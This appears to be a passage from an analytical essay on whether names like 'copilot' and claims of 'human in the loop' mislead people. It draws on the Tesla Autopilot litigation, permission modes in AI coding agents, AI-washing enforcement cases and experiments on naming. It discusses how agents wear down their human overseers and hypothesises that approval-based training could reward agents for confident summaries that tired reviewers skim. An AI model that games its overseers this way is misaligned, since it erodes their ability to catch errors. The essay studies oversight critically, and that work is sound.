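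The parties disagreed about what McGee expected of the car. According to the plaintiffs, he thought that if a parked car was in the way, his own car "would stop and not hit it". If the plaintiffs are right, McGee understood who was responsible and still misjudged the danger. People can learn from a label that they are responsible and still have a false idea of what the machine will do. The case doesn't show that the name gave McGee this idea, since he said his beliefs came from information on the vehicle and that he had probably watched online videos.

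Tesla (2025) stated the defence directly when it asked the court to overturn the resulting $243 million judgment. It argued that every driver knows he or she is "ultimately responsible" for the car, and that McGee had ignored the on-screen warnings and never read the manual. The jury had blamed both sides, and the figures in Tesla's motion imply that jurors assigned the company about a third of the fault.

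The plaintiffs objected to the car's design as well as its warnings. The manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on a two-lane rural road. In three months of ownership, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and carried on with Autopilot. It is true in such a case that the driver is responsible, but telling him so leaves out what the manufacturer could have done to make him pay attention.

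### Duties that nobody can carry out

McGee could have looked up, but a statement of duty becomes misleading when the person has no practical way to perform the duty. To supervise an action, someone must know about it, have enough time and information to judge it, and be able to stop or reverse it. If a product leaves its users without any one of these, telling them "you're in control" misleads them about their position and creates the conditions for one of Elish's moral crumple zones.

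Some supporters of the copilot idea accept this. Making Science Public quotes the human-computer interaction researchers Sellen and Horvitz, who called for designs that "cede ultimate control and responsibility to the human user as pilot". They were addressing designers, who have to give the user control before they can fairly hand over responsibility.

Nadella's rule about first drafts suits a paragraph in Word, which does nothing until the user keeps or sends it, and a code change awaiting a programmer's review. It doesn't suit a deleted file or a payment that has left the bank. By the time a person looks at those, there is no draft left to correct, and only supervision done beforehand could have helped.

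Defenders can reply that people can be in command by setting limits beforehand, as a ship's captain does by leaving standing orders before going to sleep. The command-line version of GitHub Copilot allows this. A user can let the agent run every tool without asking but forbid it to delete files with the `rm` command or publish code with `git push`. For unattended work, this is the most convincing meaning of "you are always in charge". It requires much more foresight than reading a suggestion does, because users must think of the harmful action before the agent attempts it.

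### One name for several levels of autonomy

An instruction also fails if people can't tell which duty it gives them. "Copilot" once meant that a programmer should read each suggestion, but it now covers agents that need limits set in advance and their work inspected afterwards.

Microsoft and GitHub have presented this as the natural growth of one product. In a 2024 interview, Dohmke told Sequoia Capital that "copilots and agents is kind of like the same thing", and stressed that users could edit what each agent proposed, so "you're still in charge". The contrast with an autopilot had become hard to maintain by April 2025, when Microsoft's Nadella described at an event how GitHub Copilot had progressed from completing code to chat, then to edits across several files, "and now to agents".

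Fast Company Middle East reports that the National Advertising Division, part of the US advertising industry's self-regulatory system, asked Microsoft to adjust its Copilot branding and advertising to avoid confusing consumers, partly because the company had used the name for so many products.

Defenders answer that nobody has to rely on the brand name, because modes, permissions and documentation draw the distinction. The manual for GitHub's command-line Copilot supports them. GitHub separates five arrangements:

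| Setting | What Copilot does | What remains for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Stops for the next instruction and asks permission for sensitive tools | Directing the work and approving tools |
| `--allow-all` | Uses any tool, file location or web address without asking | Answering when Copilot reaches a decision |
| `--no-ask-user` | Makes decisions it would normally ask about, but doesn't continue through successive steps | Giving each new instruction |
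| Autopilot, limited permissions | Continues until it finishes, and refuses any tool request that needs approval | Setting the task and interrupting if necessary |
| Autopilot, full permissions | Continues until it finishes and makes any change it considers necessary | Setting the task and interrupting if necessary |

GitHub's documentation carefully separates permission to use a tool from permission to carry on working, a distinction that "human in the loop" doesn't make. When programmers run Copilot from a script, GitHub recommends a cap on the number of steps because "you won't be there to intervene if something goes wrong". A programmer who has read this and types `--autopilot` has little reason to claim that the word "Copilot" misled them.

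The reply works less well for buyers and for a supplier's clients, who will probably never open the manual. Even the programmer may lose track of what they have approved. GitHub states that when a user permanently approves a web address, its domain stays approved in all that user's later sessions, so the person who approved the agent's access may have done so months ago and for a different task.

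Microsoft's designers wrote that ethical principles are "moot" unless designers build them into the interface, which is a good reason to look at the choices on screen before the documentation. On the autopilot menu, GitHub recommends full permissions. It also offers `/yolo`, slang for "you only live once", as another name for the command that grants them. Entering the command again doesn't withdraw the permissions.

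The name of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, doesn't indicate who is in charge, so its settings have to. *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a default in which the tool asks before every file change and command, and an "auto mode" in which a separate program screens each action and blocks those it judges risky. Anthropic warns that auto mode may still let some risky actions through. To use a third option, which removes the permission checks altogether, a programmer has to type `--dangerously-skip-permissions`.

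## The case that exaggeration or design matters more than euphemism

The flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions` is a blunt warning, not a euphemism. Many people who worry about AI marketing complain instead that companies exaggerate a system's autonomy because customers and investors pay for autonomy. Others think any name matters less than the design of the product and the working conditions of the people who supervise it.

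### Autonowashing

Liza Dixon, who studies how people interact with automated vehicles, proposed the word "autonowashing" in *Autonowashing* (2020), by analogy with greenwashing. It refers to the gap between how companies and the media present vehicle automation and what it can do. She cited studies indicating that such descriptions affect what people think a system can do, and later how they use it.

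In *Word*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2021) quoted her definition of autonowashing. A claim is autonowashing if it is unverified or misleading and misrepresents how much human supervision a partly automated product needs. Exaggerating what a fully autonomous system can do "reliably, under all conditions" is also autonowashing. The usual aim is to gain an edge over competitors, but autonowashing can be unintentional, as when someone innocently repeats a false claim about a car.

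Dixon's definition is about the supervision a system needs. An advertisement misstates that need when it calls a car "self-driving" even though the driver must stay attentive. "Human in the loop", by contrast, is usually a claim about the supervision a system gets, so a brochure that uses the phrase for an unattended payment agent is wrong about how the agent is supervised.

In TNW's *Autonowashing and the dangers of putting too much trust in ‘self-driving’ cars* (2020), Dixon discussed a 2016 advertisement for the Mercedes-Benz E-Class that asked whether the world was ready for "a vehicle that can drive itself". The campaign appeared around the time that a Tesla driver, Joshua Brown, died when his car, with Autopilot engaged, hit a truck. Consumers complained that the advertisement was misleading, and Mercedes eventually withdrew it. Dixon thought the official levels of driving automation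 were little help to buyers because they are "something that you need to stare at and ponder". TNW suggested that Tesla might be selling more cars because it oversells them, but offered no sales evidence.

### The people behind Presto's automated orders

US regulators have documented several examples of AI-washing, the practice of exaggerating what a company's AI does. One of the most detailed cases involves Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company whose product Presto Voice took orders at drive-throughs. In five registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto told investors that the product eliminated human order taking.

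According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the original version of Presto's own technology could not process any customer's order without human help. It turned the customer's speech into text and showed the text to a worker abroad, often in the Philippines or India. The worker entered the order, and the system read a confirmation back to the customer. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed someone to enter about 70 percent of orders.

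Presto also told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95 percent. The rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order that a contractor had typed in entirely could still count as automated. Even on that measure, Presto's own technology averaged 85 percent when the company clarified its figures in December 2023. An analyst who covered the stock had taken the rates to mean that no human of any kind intervened. The analyst is only one person, but this is more direct evidence of a mistaken belief than critics of mild labels usually have.

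Presto executives internally called the arrangement "HITL", for humans in the loop. Wilson and colleagues consider that phrase too reassuring, but it would have been bad news for Presto's investors, who thought the product didn't need humans. It would also have overstated the software's role, since people were entering every order. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to stop violating securities law but, after considering its financial condition, did not fine it.

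The Justice Department similarly alleged that Albert Saniger, who ran the shopping app Nate, used hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre to complete purchases that users believed were automated.

Exaggeration of this kind mainly endangers investors' money. The hidden workers were much more involved in Presto's system than its investors thought, so nobody was relying on unsupervised software to get orders right. Exaggerating a car's autonomy is more dangerous because the driver, who is the only supervisor, may believe the claim and stop watching the road.

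### Products that could not do the job

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has dealt with sellers whose products allegedly did much less than advertised. According to the FTC (2025), Air AI told small businesses that its "conversational AI" could replace human customer service representatives. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes advertising for an agent that could "autonomously take actions across 5,000 plus applications" and did not need "to be trained, managed, or motivated". The FTC alleged that the agent often failed at basic functions such as placing calls and scheduling appointments.

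The FTC said individual customers had lost as much as $250,000. Under a settlement announced in March 2026, the FTC sought an $18 million judgment but suspended most of it because the company and its operators could not pay. They had to pay $50,000 and stop selling business opportunities.

Growth Cave sold a programme for setting up online courses for $3,500 to $9,800. The FTC's *First Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) alleged that the company promised "AI software" that would "automate nearly 100 percent of the process". Buyers found that they had to upload their own advertisements, set appointments and enter messages to customers by hand. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026) reports that the proposed orders would forbid the defendants from misrepresenting that a product will use AI to improve its profitability,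 effectiveness or efficiency.

These cases support the claim that autonomy sells, since both companies used it to attract buyers. They are weaker evidence that false claims about autonomy caused the harm, because the FTC also accused both companies of making false promises about earnings. A buyer who expects a guaranteed $10,000 profit may not care much how the software works.

AI-washing does not always concern autonomy. In August, the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over a marketing service called "Active Listening". The firms had claimed that it targeted advertisements using conversations picked up by people's devices. The FTC said the service used no voice data and that customers received email lists bought from data brokers (Quartz, 2026). The firms misinformed buyers about what the product could do, not about who was supervising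 it.

Regulators expect to find more exaggeration. According to DLA Piper, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in December 2025 that AI companies' claims were, "not infrequently", "wildly inaccurate". The SEC's enforcement director told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*.

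Critics of euphemism can reply that enforcement cases are a poor guide to whether exaggeration or euphemism is more common. Investigators can check a claimed automation rate against a company's records, and people who lose money have a reason to complain. Investigators have much less to check when a company uses a slanted name such as "copilot".

Customers are also more likely to notice some exaggerations than euphemisms. A Growth Cave buyer who had to upload an advertisement knew that the software wasn't doing it, but a manager whose "copilot" works unattended may notice nothing until it makes an expensive mistake. Driver-assistance systems are an exception, because they can seem to live up to an exaggerated name for months before encountering a situation they can't handle.

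### Different descriptions for investors and regulators

A company can overstate and understate the autonomy of the same product. Investors want to know how much labour it saves, and regulators want to know whether a person remains in control. A company selling a payment agent like the one in Payouts' advertisement could tell investors that 13 out of 14 invoices go through without staff handling them, and tell a regulator that a person must approve any payment above $10,000.

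Both statements would be true, but investors might overestimate how well the agent works alone, while the regulator might not realize that nobody had looked at the other 13 payments. Nominal oversight makes it especially easy to give both impressions, because a reviewer who approves everything in seconds hardly reduces the labour savings, and the company can still say that a person has the final word.

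*The illusion of human-first companies* (2026), a blog post, argues that companies have an incentive to exaggerate the role of people in their work because a human-in-the-loop policy, "however hollow", gives them "a ready answer to auditors, regulators, and incident investigators". The same policy is unlikely to impress investors who hoped the product would replace the humans.

Presto's internal messages show executives considering how words would sound to different audiences. In October 2022, a senior executive warned colleagues not to mention an "automation rate" to customers "because it infers no supervision which isn't true". Three months later, the company gave investors a "non-intervention" rate above 95 percent. That same month, another executive objected that AI was "doing NONE of the work".

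The SEC order does not show that Presto gave a regulator a milder account than it gave investors. Austria's employment service came closer, since it described one algorithm in two ways, but it was answering the public. The claim that companies routinely tell investors one thing and regulators another is therefore mostly an inference from their incentives. Researchers could test it by comparing investor presentations with what the same companies tell regulators about the same products.

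### How agents wear down their overseers

Dixon wanted carmakers to adopt common terms first, but she did not expect clearer names to be enough. She told TNW that driver monitoring was "really the final step in calibrating trust". Tesla's monitoring at the time relied on a sensor that detected force on the steering wheel, but a driver can fall asleep with both hands on the wheel, regardless of the system's name.

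Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi develop the case about design for AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", and they blame the way companies currently build and deploy agents. The damage happens in several ways:

- **Users have two jobs.** They want to finish their own work and must also supervise the agent. Repeated requests for permission interrupt the work, which leads to approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny when a person has to approve many mostly harmless actions.
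- **There is too much to read.** An agent produces plans, reasoning and tool requests faster than anyone can review them, so people take shortcuts. Experienced programmers may treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passed its tests.
- **Skills decline.** People who stop doing a task get worse at spotting mistakes in it. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

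Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim. Later users would then find it even harder to notice problems.

This loop is a hypothesis. The evidence for declining skills is stronger, but some of it is self-reported, and some comes from tasks unlike supervising an agent. For example, one study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, which is weak evidence of how well an accountant would check an invoice.

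Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi give two reasons why people might not adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The first is that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent asks someone to authorize actions in the middle of a long plan. The second is that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. These are good reasons to doubt that experience alone will solve the problem, though they don't show that any loss of skill is permanent.

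They propose six kinds of remedy, which could apply to the staff who check an invoice agent's work:

| Remedy | What it involves | How an accounts department might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Making people think before they approve | A clerk chooses an account for an invoice before seeing the agent's suggestion |
| Decision design | Asking for approval only where judgement is needed, and grouping related actions | The agent presents all of one supplier's invoices together |
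| Behavioural monitoring | Measuring whether people are still checking | A manager plants a duplicate invoice to see whether the clerk catches it |
| Training and exercises | Maintaining people's own skills | Clerks regularly process invoices without the agent |
| Workload and scheduling | Preventing fatigue | Clerks take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | Giving the job to someone with the expertise and motivation to do it well | The reviewer has no target for the number of invoices approved |

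Some of these have obvious drawbacks. Measuring how long employees spend on each approval is a form of workplace surveillance, and employees may learn to wait a few seconds before clicking. Users may also prefer products that don't slow them down, so vendors that compete on convenience have a reason to leave out the friction. Employers that reward fast work also have a reason not to ask for it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi don't compare these remedies with a change of name, so their work makes it plausible that design matters more than wording but doesn't directly show it. Renaming Payables Agent would not give a clerk more time to check the invoices from 100 emails a day. An accurate name would help the clerk understand the job, but that may not be enough, since McGee said he understood his job too.

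### Replacing approvals with automated checks

If people approve almost everything without reading it, another answer is to ask them less often. Anthropic has since made auto mode, which uses a separate screening program, the default in Claude Code. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) explains Anthropic's view that checking every command becomes a bottleneck when an agent works for hours or a programmer runs several at once, but that removing the checks is dangerous. In Anthropic's internal evaluations, the screening program caught more dangerous actions than developers who clicked through the requests themselves. Claude also works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

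Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had already begun building a similar system. It approved the 90 percent of actions that were routine and sent sensitive ones to a person. He now uses auto mode for all the code he writes. He left one agent running from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m., when it had three proposed code changes ready. He still checks what Claude Code writes about his colleagues' code before they see it.

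Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the business software company Gusto, also goes back to checking each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he said.

These accounts come from satisfied customers in a vendor's own publication, so they can't show how auto mode works for everyone. Gusto found that about 10 percent of session transcripts included a blocked action. The screening program does intervene, then, but this figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions it allowed. A program that is good at blocking file deletions might be poor at noticing that the roofer has sent the same bill twice, because that takes knowledge of the business.

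Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also recommend automated checks, but to supplement human review and for matters that need no judgement. Their account of declining skills suggests that if such checks replaced routine approvals, reviewers who saw only the rare, difficult cases might be less prepared for them than those who review ordinary work every day. But a reviewer who gets three requests a day has much more time for each than one who gets 300. Which effect is larger probably depends on the work, and Vorwerck's examples don't show which is.

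Even if auto mode is safer than manual approval, it makes labels like "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" less accurate. The agent that ran overnight at Nuro acted without a human approving each action, and nobody was monitoring it if Zhou was asleep. People could still review the proposed code changes before using them.

### How words affect the choice of design

Critics of euphemism can accept nearly all of this and still think wording matters, because it can influence which design people choose. A buyer who reads "human in the loop" has less reason to ask how many approvals each reviewer handles or whether anybody tests the reviewers. A regulator who accepts the phrase as a sufficient safeguard also accepts whatever interface and workload come with it.

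Green made a version of this argument about government, where a promise of human oversight helped to justify tools that officials might otherwise have improved or rejected. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* gives a reason to expect the same with agents. Rules and guidance often list what overseers must be able to do, but rarely address whether a person could realistically do it at each decision. Neither work tests whether a franker description would have changed a buyer's or regulator's choice, so this reply describes a plausible effect but doesn't show how large it is.

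Wording and design also overlap, because interfaces contain words. GitHub could drop "recommended" from its permissions menu, and Anthropic could drop "dangerously" from its command, without changing what either agent can do, but a programmer in a hurry might well choose differently.

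## Do names and oversight claims change what users believe and do?

A programmer sees "recommended" or "dangerously" when making a choice, but most people see a product's name much earlier, in an advertisement or a news story. Researchers know most about what people infer from the names of driver-assistance systems, because car manufacturers have sold broadly similar systems under names ranging from "Driving Assistant Plus" to "Autopilot". Nearly all of that research concerns names that overstate a car's autonomy. Experiments on other kinds of AI include a few milder terms, and some have tested whether people judge a decision more favorably when told that a human oversees it.

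### Five names for driver assistance

In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers by telephone. Interviewers gave each driver two of five system names, picked at random and without the manufacturers' names, and asked which activities on a list would be safe while the system was running. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, found that "Autopilot" drew the most "safe" answers for every activity.

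According to InsideEVs' *IIHS*, 48 percent of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33 percent for ProPilot Assist and 27 percent for Super Cruise. The percentages for Traffic Jam Assist and Driving Assistant Plus were also lower than Autopilot's, and Teoh found less variation among the four other names. Six percent of drivers thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3 percent for the competing systems.

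More drivers approved of taking their hands off the wheel with Tesla's Autopilot than with Cadillac's Super Cruise, although only Super Cruise was designed for it. Super Cruise allowed hands-free driving on mapped highways and used a camera to check that drivers were looking ahead, while Tesla's manual described Autopilot's steering as a "hands-on feature". This is evidence of distortion and not merely of a difference in trust, but it isn't conclusive, since a cautious driver might think hands-free driving unsafe whatever Cadillac allows. The name "Super Cruise" may also mildly understate what the system does, as it recalls ordinary cruise control.

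Respondents may have been reacting to Autopilot's reputation as well as its name, since the system was already well known by 2018 and anyone who had followed the news about it would have recognized the name without the interviewer mentioning Tesla. Car buyers also encounter the name and reputation together. Few of the drivers had used such a system, so their answers were first impressions and may not predict what they would do behind the wheel. Teoh warned that "a name alone cannot properly instruct drivers", which is also a problem for anyone who defends "copilot" as an instruction to the user.

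### One car as "AutonoDrive" and "DriveAssist"

*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) came closer to measuring behaviour, using a road experiment. In it, 90 people who had never driven with Level 2 assistance learned how to use it and then drove about 31 miles on a Maryland highway. All of them drove the same Cadillac with Super Cruise, with its badges hidden. Half were told that the system was called "DriveAssist", and the other half "AutonoDrive".

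The training changed along with the name. Each driver received a booklet, a video or an on-road demonstration, in either a DriveAssist or an AutonoDrive version. The DriveAssist booklet showed a driver with hands resting near the wheel, while the AutonoDrive booklet showed one smiling with hands behind the head. In the AutonoDrive video, the driver let go of the wheel to open a water bottle and drink, and the narrator hurried through the system's limitations in a flat voice. Both versions contained the same safety information, and neither contained anything false.

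The experiment is therefore a good test of slanted description, but it can't show how much of the effect came from the name. A company that changed "AutonoDrive" to "DriveAssist" but kept the cheerful video might have little effect on users.

Nearly everyone understood the driver's role. After the training, 88 of the 90 correctly answered that they could take their hands and feet off the controls but had to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. The two groups still had very different ideas of what the car could do. AAA (2020), the American motoring organization whose safety foundation sponsored the research, published these comparisons:

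| Belief about the system | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist |
|---|---|---|
| It would make them more comfortable eating while driving | 65% | 27% |
| It would make them more comfortable using a handheld phone | 45% | 13% |
| It can act to avoid a car that steers into them from the side | 42% | 4% |
| It can slow down for a tight curve without the driver's help | 56% | 27% |

The training had told both groups that the system responded only to vehicles in front. Even after driving the car, 56 percent of the AutonoDrive group thought the system also detected and responded to vehicles at the car's sides, compared with 16 percent of the DriveAssist group. The rest of the presentation seems to have influenced them more than the correct statement did.

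The plaintiffs in the Florida Tesla case described the same combination in George McGee, and the Maryland results suggest it may be common among drivers.

In the AutonoDrive group, 42 percent of drivers said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11 percent in the DriveAssist group. Singer and Jenness suggest that branding may influence people even when they recognize that it misleads. That is possible, but the group percentages don't show that the people who criticized the name also overestimated the car.

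### What the drivers did

The presentation affected behaviour as well as questionnaire answers. Video from four two-minute stretches of the drive showed that AutonoDrive drivers had both hands away from the wheel 88 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for DriveAssist drivers. The gap was wider in the first stretch, soon after drivers had switched the system on, at 81 percent against 61. AutonoDrive drivers also kept their feet away from the pedals 70 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for DriveAssist drivers.

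Super Cruise permits hands-free driving, so none of this was misuse. The behavior shows that drivers who heard the more enthusiastic account were more willing to rely on the system and did so sooner. Whether that made them less safe depends on how they reacted when it stopped working.

The researchers could observe this because Super Cruise stopped working near the end of the highway. The system handed control back with a beep and a flashing red light but no advance notice. Among AutonoDrive drivers, 23 percent took more than five seconds to grasp the wheel, compared with 6 percent of DriveAssist drivers. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020) lists this difference among the study's key findings in its short summary of the same title.

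The experiment gives good evidence that the presentation changed beliefs and relaxed drivers' posture, but only weak evidence that it slowed their reactions. The researchers had set four seconds as the limit for a safe response, and the difference between the two names at that limit was not statistically significant (p = .22). The analysis covered 76 drivers, so the gap at five seconds probably reflects about half a dozen people. A researcher in the passenger seat also told slow drivers to take the wheel, which shortened some of the longest delays.

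The type of training had a clearer effect on reactions. Drivers who had watched a researcher let go of the wheel while demonstrating the system on the road were significantly less likely to respond within four seconds. They also kept their feet off the pedals 79 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for those who had read the booklet and 49 percent for those who had watched the video. These differences were larger than the one between the two brands. The type of training made little difference to what drivers said the system could do, whereas branding mainly affected those beliefs.

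### Why experience may not correct a false belief

After the drive in Maryland, the share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly thought the car would slow down for a tight curve rose from 27 to 62 percent. The same group became more confident that the car would avoid a crash in five of eight hazardous situations, while the AutonoDrive group's answers did not change significantly. The DriveAssist results contradict InsideEVs, which reassured its readers that the abilities and limitations of these systems "become clear" once people start using them.

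As predicted, the two groups ended up closer together, but much of the gap closed because the cautious drivers became overconfident. They had just spent a smooth half hour on a quiet highway, where they rarely met anything that would have exposed the system's limits. That may have been enough to weaken the effect of the warnings in their training.

Experience with a system is more helpful when it includes failures. Singer and Jenness describe a 2013 simulator experiment by Beggiato and Krems in which 51 people read about adaptive cruise control, which regulates a car's speed automatically. One group read an accurate description, another read one that left out real problems, and a third read one that included problems that didn't exist. All of them then made three simulated trips over six weeks, and their beliefs became more accurate. Trust generally rose in the groups that had read the accurate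 description or the one with nonexistent problems. It fell in the group whose description had left out real problems, which finished with the least trust.

The pessimistic description understated what the system could do, so this is one of the few results about understatement. It suggests that a company may lose little in the long run by being too modest. However, the description exaggerated the system's faults rather than hiding how much it did without permission, which is what critics say "copilot" does.

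A later experiment by the same research group followed 15 people over ten drives on real roads. The drivers tended to forget limitations of the system that they had learned about but never experienced. If office software works the same way, a clerk whose agent has handled 200 invoices correctly may be a lot like the Maryland drivers. The clerk might forget a warning about duplicate bills before the first duplicate arrives, even if the product has an accurate name and its manual states its limitations plainly.

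### When a modest name could make people less careful

DriveAssist offers some support to defenders of "copilot". Users seemed more cautious with the same product when it had a modest name and came with reminders of the driver's duty.

DriveAssist was an accurate name, though, for a system that needed constant supervision. The experiment compared accurate branding with exaggerated branding, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a name understates a system's autonomy.

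A name that understates a system's autonomy may also affect vigilance differently outside a car. A driver who underestimates the car's abilities has good reason to watch the road more closely. An office manager who hears "copilot" and concludes that the software waits for her approval has good reason to watch it less. If the software is releasing payments overnight, her mistake leaves them unsupervised. Driving experiments can't show whether people make this mistake, because a driver knows that the car is already moving.

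### "Algorithm", "computer program" and "AI"

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It’s a Computer Program! It’s an Algorithm! It’s AI!*, compared terms for software that makes decisions or helps people make them. In their first experiment, 397 people, most of them in the United Kingdom, each saw one of ten terms and no other information about the system. They rated how complex, familiar, competent and controllable the system seemed, among other qualities.

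The term closest to a euphemism was "decision support system", which implies that someone other than the system makes the decision. People who read it imagined something less complex and less competent than people who read "artificial intelligence" did, but they did not rate it as significantly more controllable by humans. This is weak evidence against critics who think mild labels mislead people mainly about who is in charge. Only about 40 people saw each term, so the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

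Calling the system a "computer", a "computer program" or, more surprisingly, a "robot" did make it seem more controllable than calling it "artificial intelligence". The choice of term accounted for 14 percent of the variation in how controllable people thought the system was, 18 percent in how competent it seemed and 44 percent in how familiar it felt. The effect on familiarity was the strongest, which might matter for a brand as widespread as "Copilot".

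The participants also judged how well the system would perform 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, compared with a human. The choice of term made no significant difference to these judgments. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with a human led participants to treat every term as simply "not a human".

The second experiment, with 622 participants, is more relevant to euphemism. Everyone read that a decision-maker acted "autonomously without human intervention" and made a decision about an employee, Chris. In one version it assigned him a piece of machinery to maintain, and in the other it evaluated his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. Within each version, the researchers varied only the term for the decision-maker, using six terms for software and, for comparison, "a manager".

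Participants rated decisions by an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" as fairer overall than decisions by "artificial intelligence". They also trusted those two, and a "robot", more than "artificial intelligence". "Computer program", arguably the plainest of the six terms, did not score significantly higher than "artificial intelligence" on either measure. The ranking also depended on the task. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings for evaluating an employee's performance and the worst for assigning his maintenance work. The terms made no significant difference on a longer questionnaire about the justice of the procedure.

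One comparison does support the critics. When the task was to assign maintenance work, people trusted "artificial intelligence" significantly less than a human manager, but the difference between the manager and a "computer program" was not significant. A dull name may therefore have made people less suspicious of software they knew was acting alone. The evidence is slight, because trust in a "robot" also did not differ significantly from trust in the manager, and "robot" is not a reassuring word.

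Together, the two experiments show that a name can change people's opinion of a system even when they are given the same facts, but not that milder names always produce more trust. Langer and colleagues left "decision support system" out of the second experiment, so they did not test whether a name that implies human control would reassure people who know that the software decides alone.

None of these experiments gave the name "copilot" to a system that acts without approval. A direct test could use the payment agent from Payouts' advertisement. Some participants would see it described as a "copilot", and others as an "autonomous agent" or under a made-up name. The researchers would ask who had approved an ordinary $800 invoice, to which the right answer is nobody, and then record whether participants lowered the spending limit or opened the log. The competing positions make different predictions:

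- Critics of mild labels would expect more wrong answers and fewer precautions under "copilot".
- Those who see the name as an instruction would expect participants to open the log more often.
- Those who think "Copilot" is now only a brand name would expect it to do no better or worse than the made-up one.

The experiment would need two versions, one in which participants saw only a short advertisement and one in which they also read the settings. If "copilot" misled people only in the first version, clear documentation would be enough to correct the misunderstanding for anyone who read it.

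### A financial adviser called David

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested a milder way of making software seem like a person than calling it an "AI employee". They randomly assigned 1,256 people to eight versions of a chatbot that gave investment advice. The versions combined a name ("David" or "bot#156"), a picture (a photograph of a man or an image of a computer) and a writing style (friendly and conversational, or procedural).

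The human name had no effect by itself. People rated how human-like the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale, and the average was 3.86 with "David" and 3.85 with the code. The conversational style raised the average from 3.71 to 4.00, and the photograph had a smaller, borderline effect. Together, the differences among the eight versions explained less than 2 percent of the variation in ratings.

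Trust in the adviser's competence or goodwill also did not differ significantly across the eight versions. This is the most reliable result on trust because participants were randomly assigned to the versions.

Reani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a human-like design can reduce the perception of risk by increasing trust. Their evidence is that participants who found the chatbot more human-like also trusted it more, and those who trusted its competence more saw less risk in following its advice. But they did not control how human-like each person found the chatbot. Someone who already liked AI might have rated it as more human-like and more trustworthy, without either opinion causing the other.

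The relation with risk was also more complicated than the conclusion suggests. Overall, people who found the chatbot more human-like thought its recommendation slightly riskier. People who trusted its competence more saw less risk, but other influences worked in the opposite direction, especially among those who said they knew a lot about finance. Among people with little financial knowledge, the link between human-likeness and lower perceived risk through trust was stronger but still small. Each additional point of human-likeness went with about a tenth of a point less perceived risk on a seven-point scale.

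The experiment concerned the risk of a bad investment. The chatbot gave advice but could not move money, so the results don't show whether a human name would make customers less careful about granting that power. They do suggest that critics should pay attention to a product's conversational style as well as its name. If Microsoft dropped the name "Copilot", a friendly style might still affect users more than the old name did.

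### Telling people that a human is involved

If critics are right that "human in the loop" reassures people, then people should find an automated decision more acceptable when they hear about human review. Several experiments have tested something close to this, but they measured whether people thought a decision was fair, not whether they thought a system was safe.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023), 267 people read about Kim, who had been refused a bank loan. Some learned that the process was fully automated, and others that a bank employee oversaw any case in which the algorithm's confidence was low. The researchers also varied whether Kim received an explanation, whether Kim could appeal and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

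Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair people thought the procedure was (p = .95). Experiments often fail to find an effect only because they are too small, so the researchers also compared the two possibilities. They found that the data were about seven times more likely if oversight made no difference than if it made one, which they describe as moderate evidence. In an unplanned analysis of separate aspects of fairness, oversight seemed to make the procedure appear slightly less consistent and more open to bias.

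The right to appeal made the procedure seem considerably fairer, whether the same system reconsidered the case with new information or a different person made a fresh decision. The people reading about Kim apparently cared more about being able to challenge a refusal than about whether an employee had looked at it beforehand.

Earlier experiments disagree. According to Yurrita and colleagues, Nagtegaal found that combining a human with an algorithm could make public employees see decisions about them as fairer, and that the effect of involving people varied with task complexity. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that people considered such combined decisions fairer than fully automated ones, although in their combined version a human supervised every decision.

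The role of the human might explain some of the disagreement. The bank's employee saw only uncertain cases, so participants could reasonably have assumed that nobody reviewed Kim's. If so, they were right to give the bank little credit for oversight. This doesn't explain Wang and colleagues' result, where the supervision was more thorough. The experiments also differed in who was affected, and an employee whose manager uses an algorithm may want human judgement more than a loan applicant does. Three experiments with different procedures are too few to tell which of these differences matters.

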